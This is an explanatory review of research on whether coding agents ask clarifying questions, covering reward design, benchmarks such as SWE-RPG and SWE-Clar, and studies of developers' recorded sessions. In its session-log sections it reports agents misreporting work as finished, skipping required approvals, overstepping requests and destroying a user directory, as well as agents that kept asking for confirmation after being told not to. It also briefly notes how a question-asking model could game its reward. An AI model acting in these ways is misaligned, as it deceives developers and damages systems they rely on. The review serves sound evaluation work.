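If models can code but don't ask questions, developers could train them to ask. An early attempt, *Can Code Language Models Learn Clarification-Seeking Behaviors?* (2025), fine-tuned a model on synthetic examples of incomplete problems. On a benchmark of problems that needed clarification, the model asked questions about 64% of the time. About 52% of its responses counted as good questions, more than twice the rate for models without this training.

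Later work uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different questions and training favours those that earn a higher reward. The obvious reward is whether the finished code works, but that would mean running a coding agent through a whole task for every set of questions. For the small question-writing model in *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya and colleagues instead scored each set of questions in four stages:

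1. Does the report already contain the answers?
2. Are the questions specific to this report, or could they apply to any bug?
3. Could the person who wrote the report answer them?
4. Do they concern the categories of information that affect success most?

The order of the stages matters because, without the first, the model could earn the third reward by asking questions already answered in the report, which a user can easily answer. If more than half of the questions fail either of the first two stages, the set earns no reward from later stages.

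After training, 26.4% of the model's questions were about error information, compared with 10.2% of GPT-5's, which probably explains how it matched GPT-5's results with fewer questions. Fine-tuning on examples alone had produced a resolve rate of 24.2%, and reinforcement learning added 12.6 points. On one report, GPT-5 asked only questions that the user couldn't answer, and the trained model asked none. The trained model was still worse than GPT-5 at noticing gaps that only a deep understanding of the code would reveal, which may include the location of a signing key.

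Trinh and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen3 32B, on HiL-Bench tasks. The model earned 0.3 points for each question that targeted a blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end of the task, it also earned from 0 to 1 points, equal to the share of blockers it had found. The reward didn't depend on whether the code worked.

Training improved precision, recall and the share of tasks solved on 30 new tasks of each type. A model trained only on database tasks also asked better questions on software tasks, and vice versa. This suggests that the model learned something general about recognising gaps, although 30 tasks is a small test.

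The reward also sets a threshold for asking. In a task with four blockers, finding one earns 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 points, and a wasted question loses 0.1. Asking raises the expected reward when the chance of finding a new blocker is above 0.1 / 0.65, or about 15%. This threshold is the same whether the blocker concerns a log message or customers' tax numbers. Under the earlier rule, the threshold was far lower for a production signing tool than for a test on a laptop. A better reward would give more weight to blockers where a wrong guess would do more harm.

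Every HiL-Bench task contains at least three blockers. A model trained only on such tasks is never given a complete request, so it could learn to always look for something to ask.

### Asking too much

Most models in ClarifyCodeBench asked too few questions. The problems had 1.65 missing details on average, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked only 0.29 questions per problem, and slightly fewer in its reasoning mode. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked 2.2, more than it needed, and many of them weren't about the important missing details. In the later *CONTRA* experiments, Fang and colleagues added 80 complete problems that required no questions. They ran two coding agents on the same model, Qwen3.8-27B. OpenHands asked questions on 32.5% of the complete problems and Claude Code on 5%. Despite asking more, OpenHands found only 8.4% of the details that were actually missing, compared with 6.3% for Claude Code.

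An older method, ClarifyGPT, writes several programs from the same request and asks a question if their outputs differ. Averaged over four models, only 17% of its questions addressed an important gap, because outputs also differ when one program has a bug. The *CONTRA* method filters out many such questions. With GPT-5.5, it found more than twice as many gaps as simple prompting, but the share of correct programs rose only from 62.5% to 64.6%. Even good questions may not be worth the interruption when a strong model can guess most of the missing details.

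Asking also takes more of the user's time if the questions come one by one. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) measured this with 2,250 incomplete versions of 750 programming problems. Its Average Turns to Clarify is the average turn at which the agent obtained each missing detail, which was 1.5 for GPT-5-Coder and 2.4 for Qwen2.5-Coder. The average leaves out details that the agent never obtained, so an agent could score a perfect 1 by asking one good question and missing everything else. The score is therefore useful only alongside the share of missing details the agent found.

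That share was 95% for GPT-5-Coder in longer conversations, compared with the 15% mentioned earlier for GPT-5.5, which could choose whether to ask. The problems and models differ, but so does the set-up, because *ClarEval* tests models in conversations designed for clarification. Models seem much better at asking questions when the situation calls for them than at recognizing such situations.

### Finding the assumptions an agent didn't report

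None of these scores gives an agent credit for stating an assumption. Fang and colleagues came closer with a Claude Code plugin that looks for unreported choices after the agent has finished. One process extracts the decisions from the agent's final report. Another reads the request and the code changes, but not the report, and lists the decisions it finds. The plugin combines the two lists.

They tested it on 40 small tasks from six Python projects, using Claude Opus 5. The combined lists contained 262 decisions, and 116 of them (44%) were missing from the agent's own account. Only 2.9% of the entries in Claude Code's normal replies included what the request had left open, what the agent had chosen, and what else the user might have wanted. With the plugin, 46.3% did.

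In a demonstration, the extra report took about 90 seconds and cost $0.17. Replacing a release key would take more time and money, but the report helps only if it reaches someone who will act on it. Claude Opus 5 judged the quality of the reports, and the study didn't test whether developers corrected more mistakes after reading them. The plugin also runs after the work is done, which is too late if the agent has already published a signed release.

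### Caution when more is at stake

An agent that followed the earlier rule would ask more readily as the possible damage increased. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tests this with 69 groups of tasks in running and deploying software, all drawn from real incidents. Within each group, the environment and the safe action stay the same, but the wording varies in how clearly it states the goal and identifies the system to act on, and in how much damage a mistake could do. For example, a request to restart "the database" is harder to interpret if the company has one for testing and one for customers.

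The researchers tested five configurations of OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex, and checked whether each agent acted on the wrong system or did more than the user had authorised. Agents acted on the wrong system mainly because the target was unclear. Signs that a mistake could do a lot of damage only weakly affected what the agents did.

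## SWE-RPG and SWE-Clar, benchmarks built from real projects

Ambig-SWE and HiL-Bench create gaps by removing or altering details in complete tasks, so their gaps may differ from the ones people leave by accident. Two benchmarks from later in 2026 use requests with accidental gaps. SWE-RPG, published in August, gives an agent a real request from an open-source project but nobody to ask, so the agent has to infer the missing requirements. SWE-Clar, published in October, uses paid freelance jobs and has the agent interview a simulated client before building.

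### What 163 requests left out

In *SWE-RPG*, Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026) paired each issue (a bug report or feature request) with the code change that the project's developers accepted in response. They began with more than 2,000 pairs from over 100 Python and Java projects. They discarded pairs without relevant, stable tests or a working environment, and those whose missing requirements they couldn't verify. This left 163 tasks from 31 projects.

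GPT-5.4 compared each issue with the repository, the developers' discussion and the accepted change to find requirements the issue had left out. It wrote each missing requirement as a question and answer, and two of the researchers reviewed every one. Issues were missing 4.53 requirements on average.

One task comes from OpenRefine, a program for cleaning up messy data. According to the issue, importing a tab-separated (TSV) file removed spaces at the start and end of values, even when the user had turned trimming off. The fix also had to leave comma-separated (CSV) files alone, which the issue didn't mention. One function handles both formats, so an agent could easily change the behaviour of both. The developers' fix changed two settings in the TSV part. An agent could infer that CSV behaviour should stay the same, because the issue mentions only TSV files, and could check whether existing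 tests depend on it.

To decide consistently what counts as a missing requirement, the researchers interviewed ten experienced engineers from large technology companies. They asked what the engineers need to know before writing code, which missing facts they usually have to find out, and which omissions cause the most mistakes. The interviews produced six categories. The averages below come from the benchmark, and the questions about the release-signing script are invented.

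| Category | Average per task | Possible question about the signing script |
|---|---|---|
| Functional intent | 1.21 | Should it sign the installer as well as the archive? |
| Interfaces and protocols | 0.99 | Which signature format do customers' updaters accept? |
| Technical context | 0.72 | Does the build machine have access to a signing device? |
| Business semantics | 0.60 | Does a test version count as a release? |
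| Data-structure semantics | 0.54 | What does an empty version field mean? |
| Code structure and naming | 0.47 | Which folder do release scripts belong in? |

Technical context is the category closest to deployment. It makes up about 16% of the missing requirements, and no task has more than two. The paper doesn't define the category or give an example, so the question about the signing device is a guess at what belongs there. The benchmark's actual items are probably less specific to one organisation, because every task has to run in a self-contained Docker container. One might be which library version a fix must support.

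### How often agents missed the requirements

Zhou and colleagues ran three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode) with six models each, and each combination attempted every task twice. The agents received the original issue and the repository, but not the list of missing requirements. They solved 31.5% of the tasks on average. The best combination, OpenCode with Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, solved 49.7%, and the worst, Codex with MiniMax-M3, solved 17.8%.

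GPT-5.6 Sol then read the record of each failed run, along with the missing requirements and a reference plan, and judged the earliest stage at which the agent went wrong. The stages were understanding the requirements, planning and writing the code, and a fourth label covered other causes such as time-outs. Missed requirements caused 24.5% to 46.0% of runs to fail, depending on the combination, and were the most common cause of failure in most combinations. Overall, 46.7% of runs failed at the requirements or planning stage, about two thirds of all failures.

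The researchers checked 50 failed runs by hand and agreed with the judge on 46. The sample is small, so the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 81% to 97%. It is also unclear how many of these runs would have succeeded with a fuller request, because the judge recorded only the earliest mistake. An agent that misunderstood a requirement might have written faulty code even if it had understood it.

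The choice of agent affects why runs fail, even with the same model. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Codex and Claude Code solved similar shares of tasks, 40.5% and 39.3%. Missed requirements caused 40.5% of Claude Code's runs to fail, compared with 26.4% of Codex's. Coding mistakes caused 23.9% of Codex's runs to fail, compared with 7.4% of Claude Code's. A more complete request would therefore probably help Claude Code more.

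Some of the missed requirements may have been impossible to infer. The evidence for a requirement could come from the accepted code change, which the agent never sees. If the developers could reasonably have chosen something else and nothing in the repository revealed their choice, the agent needed to ask them.

The issues in SWE-RPG, however, are fairly detailed, averaging 301 words. In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) examined 718 opening requests that developers had sent to coding agents and found that 88% contained only a statement of the problem or feature, sometimes with a minor extra such as a link. Agents in real use may therefore have to infer more than SWE-RPG requires.

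### An interview before the work starts

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 software jobs from Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. Each client had paid at least US$4,000. GPT-6 Astra extracted 512 requirements, about five per job, from the original requests and the messages between client and freelancer, including some the client had only implied. Two reviewers with industry experience checked the resulting tasks.

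For each job, the agent gets an incomplete request and a folder of starting files. It can read the files and ask a simulated client, played by GPT-5.6 Luna, any number of questions. The client has every requirement but answers only what the agent asks. If the agent requests the whole specification at once, the client asks which part to discuss first.

A supervisor model checks each answer before the agent receives it. It flagged answers to 561 of 4,418 questions for revision. Revision corrected an error in 46% of those cases and introduced a new one in 3%.

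The interview ends when the agent decides that it is ready, and two separate runs then start from the same conversation. In one, the agent builds the software without further help, and the job passes only if the software passes every test. In the other, the agent answers questions about what the software should do, and a judge model marks each answer as correct, partly correct or incorrect. The runs are separate so that the agent building the software can't learn requirements from the questions. For example, it would learn from "Which cancellations qualify for a refund?" that some don't.

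GPT-6 Astra did best on both measures, passing 67% of the jobs and scoring 87.5% for understanding. Claude Opus 5 passed 63%, Claude Fable 5.1 passed 60%, and GLM-5.3 Flash, the weakest of the nine models, passed 39%. The margins of error for the top three overlap, and Astra may have had an advantage because it helped write the requirements, the tests and the reference solutions.

### What the interview was worth

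Li and colleagues tested two of the cheaper models under three conditions: no questions allowed, the usual interview, and complete requirements from the start.

| Model and condition | Jobs passed | Individual requirements passed | Understanding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, no questions | 6% | 37.5% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, after interview | 49% | 82.7% | 71.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, complete requirements | 75% | 93.2% | 93.1% |
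| GLM-5.3 Flash, no questions | 5% | 36.0% | 35.1% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, after interview | 39% | 77.8% | 73.2% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, complete requirements | 71% | 91.1% | 96.2% |

Without asking questions, both models met more than a third of the individual requirements, using the request, the starting files and their own guesses. They passed very few jobs because a single wrong guess is enough to fail a job. The interview closed 62% of Luna's gap between no questions and complete requirements, and 52% of Flash's.

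With complete requirements, Luna passed 75% of the jobs, at least as many as Astra did after an interview. In the main test, Luna cost about $0.10 per job and Astra $5.39. Writing down its requirements may therefore help a team as much as paying for a much stronger model, though the writing takes time.

### Why the answers did not close the gap

The main reason is probably that the agents stopped asking too soon. By the end of the interview, the client had fully explained only 34% to 54% of the initially hidden requirements, depending on the model. (These averages exclude interviews with an unusual number of questions.) The client never volunteered the remaining requirements, so the agents had to infer them from partial answers and the starting files.

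Agents also misunderstood some of the answers they received. When the client had fully explained a hidden requirement, the models later described it incorrectly in 2.8% to 6.4% of cases and incompletely in another 2.4% to 14.9%.

For 6.1% to 7.8% of all requirements, the model described the behaviour correctly but its code still failed the test. In one job, Luna wrote that badly formed historical data should cause an error, while a valid but empty history should give an empty result. But its program first converted the input to a list, which turned an invalid empty input into a valid one, so the error never appeared. A quarter of Luna's jobs failed even with complete requirements, so better questions alone wouldn't have prevented every failure.

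Answers that arrive in pieces may also be harder to use than a single document. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ICAE-Bench*, had agents build 480 software projects from vague requests, with up to 16 questions to a simulated user. On 50 of the smaller projects, they also gave agents every available answer in advance, attached to the vague request. Four of the six models still did worse than with one complete, organised specification. An agent that has interviewed a client might do better if it turned the answers into a short specification before coding.

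### Asking before or during the work

In another experiment, Li and colleagues let Luna and Flash alternate between asking questions and writing code. Luna's pass rate fell from 49% to 26% and Flash's from 39% to 13%, and their understanding scores fell too. Li and colleagues suggest that new answers kept changing the agents' earlier decisions, and that the agents confused old assumptions with current requirements.

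This result and HiL-Bench's are both consistent with exploring first and asking before writing much code, though they seem to conflict. In HiL-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 found few blockers until it had access to the database and its documentation, but SWE-Clar agents could also read the starting files before and during the interview. The SWE-Clar comparison covers only two models, both among the weakest in the main test, and stronger ones may cope better with late answers.

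Real clients may not be able to answer everything early. In the Upwork conversations where clients added requirements after the first request, on average 69% of those additions came in the first quarter of the conversation. The rest came later, perhaps because the client hadn't thought of them earlier or had changed their mind. The simulated client knows all the requirements from the first question, which makes an early interview look more effective than it would be in practice.

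### What the local stand-ins remove

Li and colleagues started with 122 Upwork jobs and kept 100 that they could reproduce on a local machine, without access to client accounts, and check with automatic tests. They replaced the clients' business records with invented ones, and client accounts and deployment environments with controlled local services.

This was reasonable, because it protects the clients' privacy, it lets other researchers repeat the tests, and few clients would give an experimental agent access to their cloud account. But it also removes many of the facts that a model would ask for about a KMS or CA.

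Suppose a client had wanted tax numbers encrypted with a key in its own AWS account. The researchers would have had to drop the job or replace the key service with a local stand-in. With a stand-in, the agent could write a correct call to `GenerateDataKey` without finding out which of the client's keys is for customer records, which programs may decrypt those records, or whether the key has to stay in a particular country. If a local stand-in for the orders service used plain HTTP, the agent would also have no reason to ask where the client publishes its root certificate.

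The "complete requirements" in the three-way comparison are therefore complete only for the local version of each job. A program could pass every test and still be impossible to deploy under the client's security rules. Li and colleagues also excluded messages about access arrangements from their analysis of when clients revealed requirements, and a client might well have mentioned a cloud account or an internal network in those messages.

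SWE-RPG loses deployment facts in a different way, because how the code will run is settled before the agent starts. Each task had to run in a container, which cut the candidates from more than 1,000 to just over 400. Projects that depend on outside services were probably more likely to drop out. When an automatic build failed, a researcher identified the missing software or configuration and supplied it for the next attempt.

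Other benchmarks have similar limits. Peng and colleagues kept only projects whose original tests all passed in Docker. OpenAI's *Introducing the SWE-Lancer benchmark* announced an earlier set of more than 1,400 Upwork tasks, released with a single Docker image.

These ready-made environments can make deployment information look unimportant. Kim and colleagues removed one kind of information after another from bug reports and tested four models on the results. Leaving out the environment details had no measurable effect, while leaving out the desired behaviour lowered the success rate by 8 percentage points. But every task ran in a container prepared for that project, so the agent already had a suitable environment and could inspect it. The missing details could matter far more for a signing script that has to run on a build server the agent has never seen.

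A direct test like the one proposed earlier could keep some of these facts. For example, it could include a mock key service with two keys and a simulated client who knows that the company has approved only one for customer data.

### Facts in the code and facts in someone's head

SWE-RPG's design suits facts that an agent can infer from the repository. If the release job already calls a signing tool, a test of this kind would catch an agent that missed this and created `release-key.pem`. It couldn't show whether an agent that found no such evidence would ask a sensible question. Like the earlier benchmarks, it gives no credit for stating an assumption.

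SWE-Clar's design suits cases that depend on facts only the client knows, such as a contract that requires hardware protection for the key. Its separate scores help show whether a job failed because the agent misunderstood the contract or because it wrote faulty code. But the instructions tell the agent to interview the client, so the benchmark can't show whether the agent would have noticed that it needed to ask.

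SWE-Clar's scoring also doesn't penalize questions. An agent that asks 40 questions can score as well as one that asks 10, though a developer who needs a script quickly would prefer the second. Under this scoring, c in the earlier rule is zero, so any question that might help is worth asking.

Neither benchmark covers the case where a fact is missing from the repository and the person making the request doesn't know it either, as can happen when a platform team manages the keys. A more realistic simulated client would sometimes reply, "I don't know. You'd have to check with the platform team." The test could then check whether the agent finished the rest of the script without creating a key.

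## Wrong guesses in developers' recorded sessions

The simulated users in these benchmarks answer from a prepared list, whereas recorded sessions show what real developers asked for and how they responded when an agent got it wrong. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 such sessions from 1,639 repositories in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*.

### Finding the corrections

Most of the sessions (14,789) came from developers who exported their chats with SpecStory and published them on GitHub. The other 5,785 came from an early release of *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of sessions from developers who agreed to public logging. The agents ran either in code editors or on the command line.

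GPT-5.4 read each session and recorded every episode in which the agent failed to do what the developer had asked or meant and the developer then objected. It had to support each episode with quotations. This produced 29,896 candidates. In a second pass, the model discarded those whose quotations didn't support the claim, leaving 16,118.

Two experts checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% of them genuine. They also looked for missed episodes in 30 sessions and gave the method an average of 1.77 out of 2 for completeness. GPT-5.4 then labelled what went wrong in each episode and why. In a sample of 100, its labels matched the experts' 84% of the time for what went wrong and 72% for the cause, so the figures for causes are less certain.

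### Guesses, haste and ignored instructions

Agents misread the developer's intent in 27.0% of the episodes. In 44.1% of those cases, the request had left out something important and the agent guessed it wrong. One developer asked, "could we paginate?" The agent added infinite scroll, which loads more items as the user scrolls, and the developer then asked how to get to the next page.

The table shows the causes of all the episodes, including those with other symptoms. The shares add up to more than 100% because an episode can have two causes.

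| Cause | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to follow a clear instruction | 36.5% | Marking tasks as done without the approval the developer required |
| Impossible to tell from the log | 26.9% | Reporting a feature as finished when it fails on first use |
| Underspecified instruction | 15.4% | Adding infinite scroll instead of page links |
| Acting before learning enough about the project | 11.1% | Writing a test that expects the wrong result from an existing function |
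| Doing more than the developer asked | 9.5% | Changing a slide's shape when asked why it looked that way |
| Losing earlier context | 4.3% | Deleting a file the developer had asked to keep |
| Following a default over a stated preference | 2.4% | Adding extra checks to a script that had to be minimal |

Underspecified instructions and hasty action together account for at most about a quarter of the episodes, and they need different remedies. An agent can avoid writing a wrong test by reading the function first. When it's unclear what a developer means by "paginate", the agent may have to ask.

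The largest cause is failure to follow a clear instruction, which better questions wouldn't fix. This is another reason to back up an instruction file with a check in the release job. Some developers also complained that agents kept asking for confirmation after being told not to. Tang and colleagues don't count these complaints separately, but the complaints show that extra questions can also break an instruction.

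These figures are shares of the mistakes that developers corrected. An agent that fills a gap correctly produces no episode, so this data doesn't show how many guesses succeeded. The figures therefore don't give the chance that a guess is wrong, which is p in the earlier rule.

### How often Claude Code asks

Anthropic has published figures on how often its own coding agent stops to ask. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company reports on 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. On the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest. It also asked more often than people interrupted it. Cosmic, a software company that summarised the study, gives the rates for the most complex tasks as 16.4% of turns for questions and 7.1% for interruptions. (A turn is everything the agent does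 in response to one message.)

Anthropic also grouped the reasons for stopping and for interrupting. These are the most common:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
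| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

An agent writing the signing script has to stop for a missing credential if it tries to use an HSM, because it needs to ask for the PIN. It can avoid that interruption by creating `release-key.pem`, so the wrong design also makes the session smoother.

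The 32% figure includes ordinary corrections as well as missing context, so unstated facts caused a smaller share of interruptions. People new to Claude Code interrupted it in about 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. If the 32% applies to both groups, people stepped in to supply context or corrections in roughly 2% to 3% of turns. Experienced users let the agent run without approving each action about twice as often as new users. They seem to watch the work and step in when something looks wrong, which helps only if they can recognise the problem.

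Anthropic is measuring its own product and has a commercial interest in showing that the product asks questions when it should. Claude assigned the labels, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the sessions. The company acknowledges that some questions may be unnecessary or badly timed, and that features such as planning mode may affect the results.

### Interruptions and objections in SWE-chat

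Clarifying questions were rarer in SWE-chat, an outside dataset that had grown to almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories by September 2026. In its Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification in about 3% of turns. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, and in another 45.7% they pushed back after it had finished.

Baumann and colleagues call the gap between their figure and Anthropic's surprising. The two figures cover different developers and tasks, and clarifications may have been counted differently. Baumann and colleagues' example of a clarification uses Claude Code's multiple-choice question form. If they counted only those forms, they would have missed questions that the agent wrote in an ordinary reply. Agents also asked for clarification more often in turns that began with a request to write or change code (6.8%) than in turns that began with a request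 to explain or test it (2.7%).

The 45.7% includes developers who changed their minds, as well as those who reported a bug or rejected the work, so it is not an error rate. A small language model assigned these labels, and it agreed with human reviewers on whether a message was pushback 79% of the time. The figure does not independently confirm Tang and colleagues' results, because the two studies share thousands of sessions.

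The interruptions suggest that planning modes are useful. Presenting a finished plan makes up only 0.1% of Claude Code's actions, but it was the last action before 14.7% of interruptions. Developers often read the plan and stopped the agent before it changed any code.

A plan helps less when the important choice looks like a detail. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and which approach to take, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write. Deciding where a script keeps its key could fall into either group. A developer who sees this as part of writing the code will probably leave it to the agent.

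### What the mistakes cost

In 90.5% of the episodes that Tang and colleagues studied, the only harm was the developer's wasted effort or lost trust. Another 8.4% damaged the code or another system in a way that was easy to reverse. Only 11 episodes, or 0.07%, caused damage that was hard to reverse.

In one of the 11, which involved Terraform, a developer wanted users to log in without a password, and the agent changed the settings of the company's user directory in Amazon's login service. The change replaced the directory and destroyed existing users' data. The agent then proposed changes that would have deleted the new directory too. A developer who works with live accounts would expect an agent to preserve them without being told.

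These are only the consequences visible in the conversation. The experts and GPT-5.4 agreed on severity 64% of the time, and in 90.7% of episodes the log doesn't show whether anyone fixed the problem. In the rest, the agent fixed the problem unprompted only 3% of the time. Agents did better with malformed commands, correcting about 20% of those whose repair is visible, probably because the error message appeared at once. For example, one agent joined two commands with `&&` in a version of PowerShell that doesn't accept it, and the command failed immediately.

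Developers send no such message when an agent puts a key in the wrong place. If an agent creates `release-key.pem` at a company whose certificate requires the key to be stored in hardware, the signature still passes its test and the developer thanks the agent. Because the developer doesn't object, the session contains no episode.

Tang and colleagues' filter would remove the case even if GPT-5.4 suspected a problem. Of the 13,778 candidates it discarded, about 39% criticised the agent for something the developer hadn't objected to. Some of these claimed that the agent should have asked first. Another 9% depended on facts about the project that the quotations didn't show, such as the correct value for a setting. The filter was reasonable, because when the researchers checked 30 of the extra episodes that a looser version let in, 27 were wrong. But it makes the 90.5% figure very weak evidence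 about security design.

### Errors that nobody notices during the session

Other evidence suggests that unnoticed errors are common. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. It labeled 63% of them as containing a failure, and in 79% of those the user gave no sign of noticing. Many of these conversations had only one user message, so the user had no chance to object in the log. Among longer conversations, the unnoticed share was 50%.

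When Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of the opening messages to recent models, the failure rate fell from 41.7% to below 10%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made a silent assumption in 10.0% of its replies, compared with 15.8% of the original ChatGPT replies. It answered without asking for clarification in 21.7%, down from 39.5%, though many of those requests may not have needed clarification.

The 79% figure comes from general conversations and is a poor estimate for coding, because software development had the strongest association with failures that users noticed. Programmers can run the code and see an error, but running it won't reveal a mistake that passes every test.

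Users in SWE-chat didn't seem to object more often when code had more security flaws. An automated scanner found 0.47 new security problems per 1,000 lines when an agent wrote at least 99% of the code that a developer saved, compared with 0.12 when people wrote all of it. Users pushed back about equally often in both kinds of session. The projects may differ in other ways, and a third of the scanner's findings concerned a single rule about automated build files. Even so, frequent objections don't mean that users are catching the security problems.

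Some problems stay in the code long after the session. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) used similar scanners to track about 302,600 commits by coding agents in public repositories. The agents introduced about 1.5 times as many security problems as they fixed. Of all the problems tracked, most of them minor matters of style and maintenance, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the code. Leaked credentials can last even longer. GitGuardian retested leaked passwords and access keys that had worked in 2022 and found that over 64% still worked in January 2026.

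Scanners can find only some of the mistakes that users miss. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports 48 hard-coded credentials in 675 proposed code changes. A scanner could recognise these credentials from the code alone, but not a wrong choice of KMS key.

### What logs and benchmarks can each measure

Researchers can use session logs to see what developers leave out of their requests when nobody has removed details on purpose, and whether those developers read the agent's plan or lose patience with its questions. A benchmark with a simulated user can't measure real developers' patience.

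Benchmarks are better than recorded sessions at finding silent mistakes, because their designers decide the correct answer in advance. In the direct test proposed earlier, an agent that wrongly created a key file would fail even if the simulated user approved of it. Researchers can also run the same task with and without the missing fact. In a recorded session, they see only one version, so they can't tell whether a question would have prevented the mistake.

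The logs also come from an unusual group. Developers who publish their sessions mostly work on public code, and about 16% of SWE-chat's sessions come from the repository of the company that makes the logging tool. Few of the sessions are likely to involve a bank's key service or an internal certificate authority. SWE-chat also misses sessions in which the developer discarded all of the agent's work, because the tool publishes a log only alongside saved code.

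Researchers have started to combine the two methods. Baumann and colleagues describe benchmarks that turn SWE-chat sessions into repeatable tasks with a simulated user, and *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) also simulates users from recorded sessions. The instructions for labelling pushback in *SWE-WhatIf* separate corrections from messages that add information the agent couldn't have had. This matters for deployment facts because an agent can be blamed for not reading the release job, but it couldn't have known about an HSM that arrives next month.

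A simulated developer based on these logs would probably miss whatever the original developer missed, such as the key file. Finding such mistakes requires following the code after the session ends, which Anthropic says it cannot do with its usage data. A company could do this with its own records. Whenever it replaces a key or moves data to another key service, it could look up the session that produced the original code and check whether the agent searched, asked or stated its assumption.
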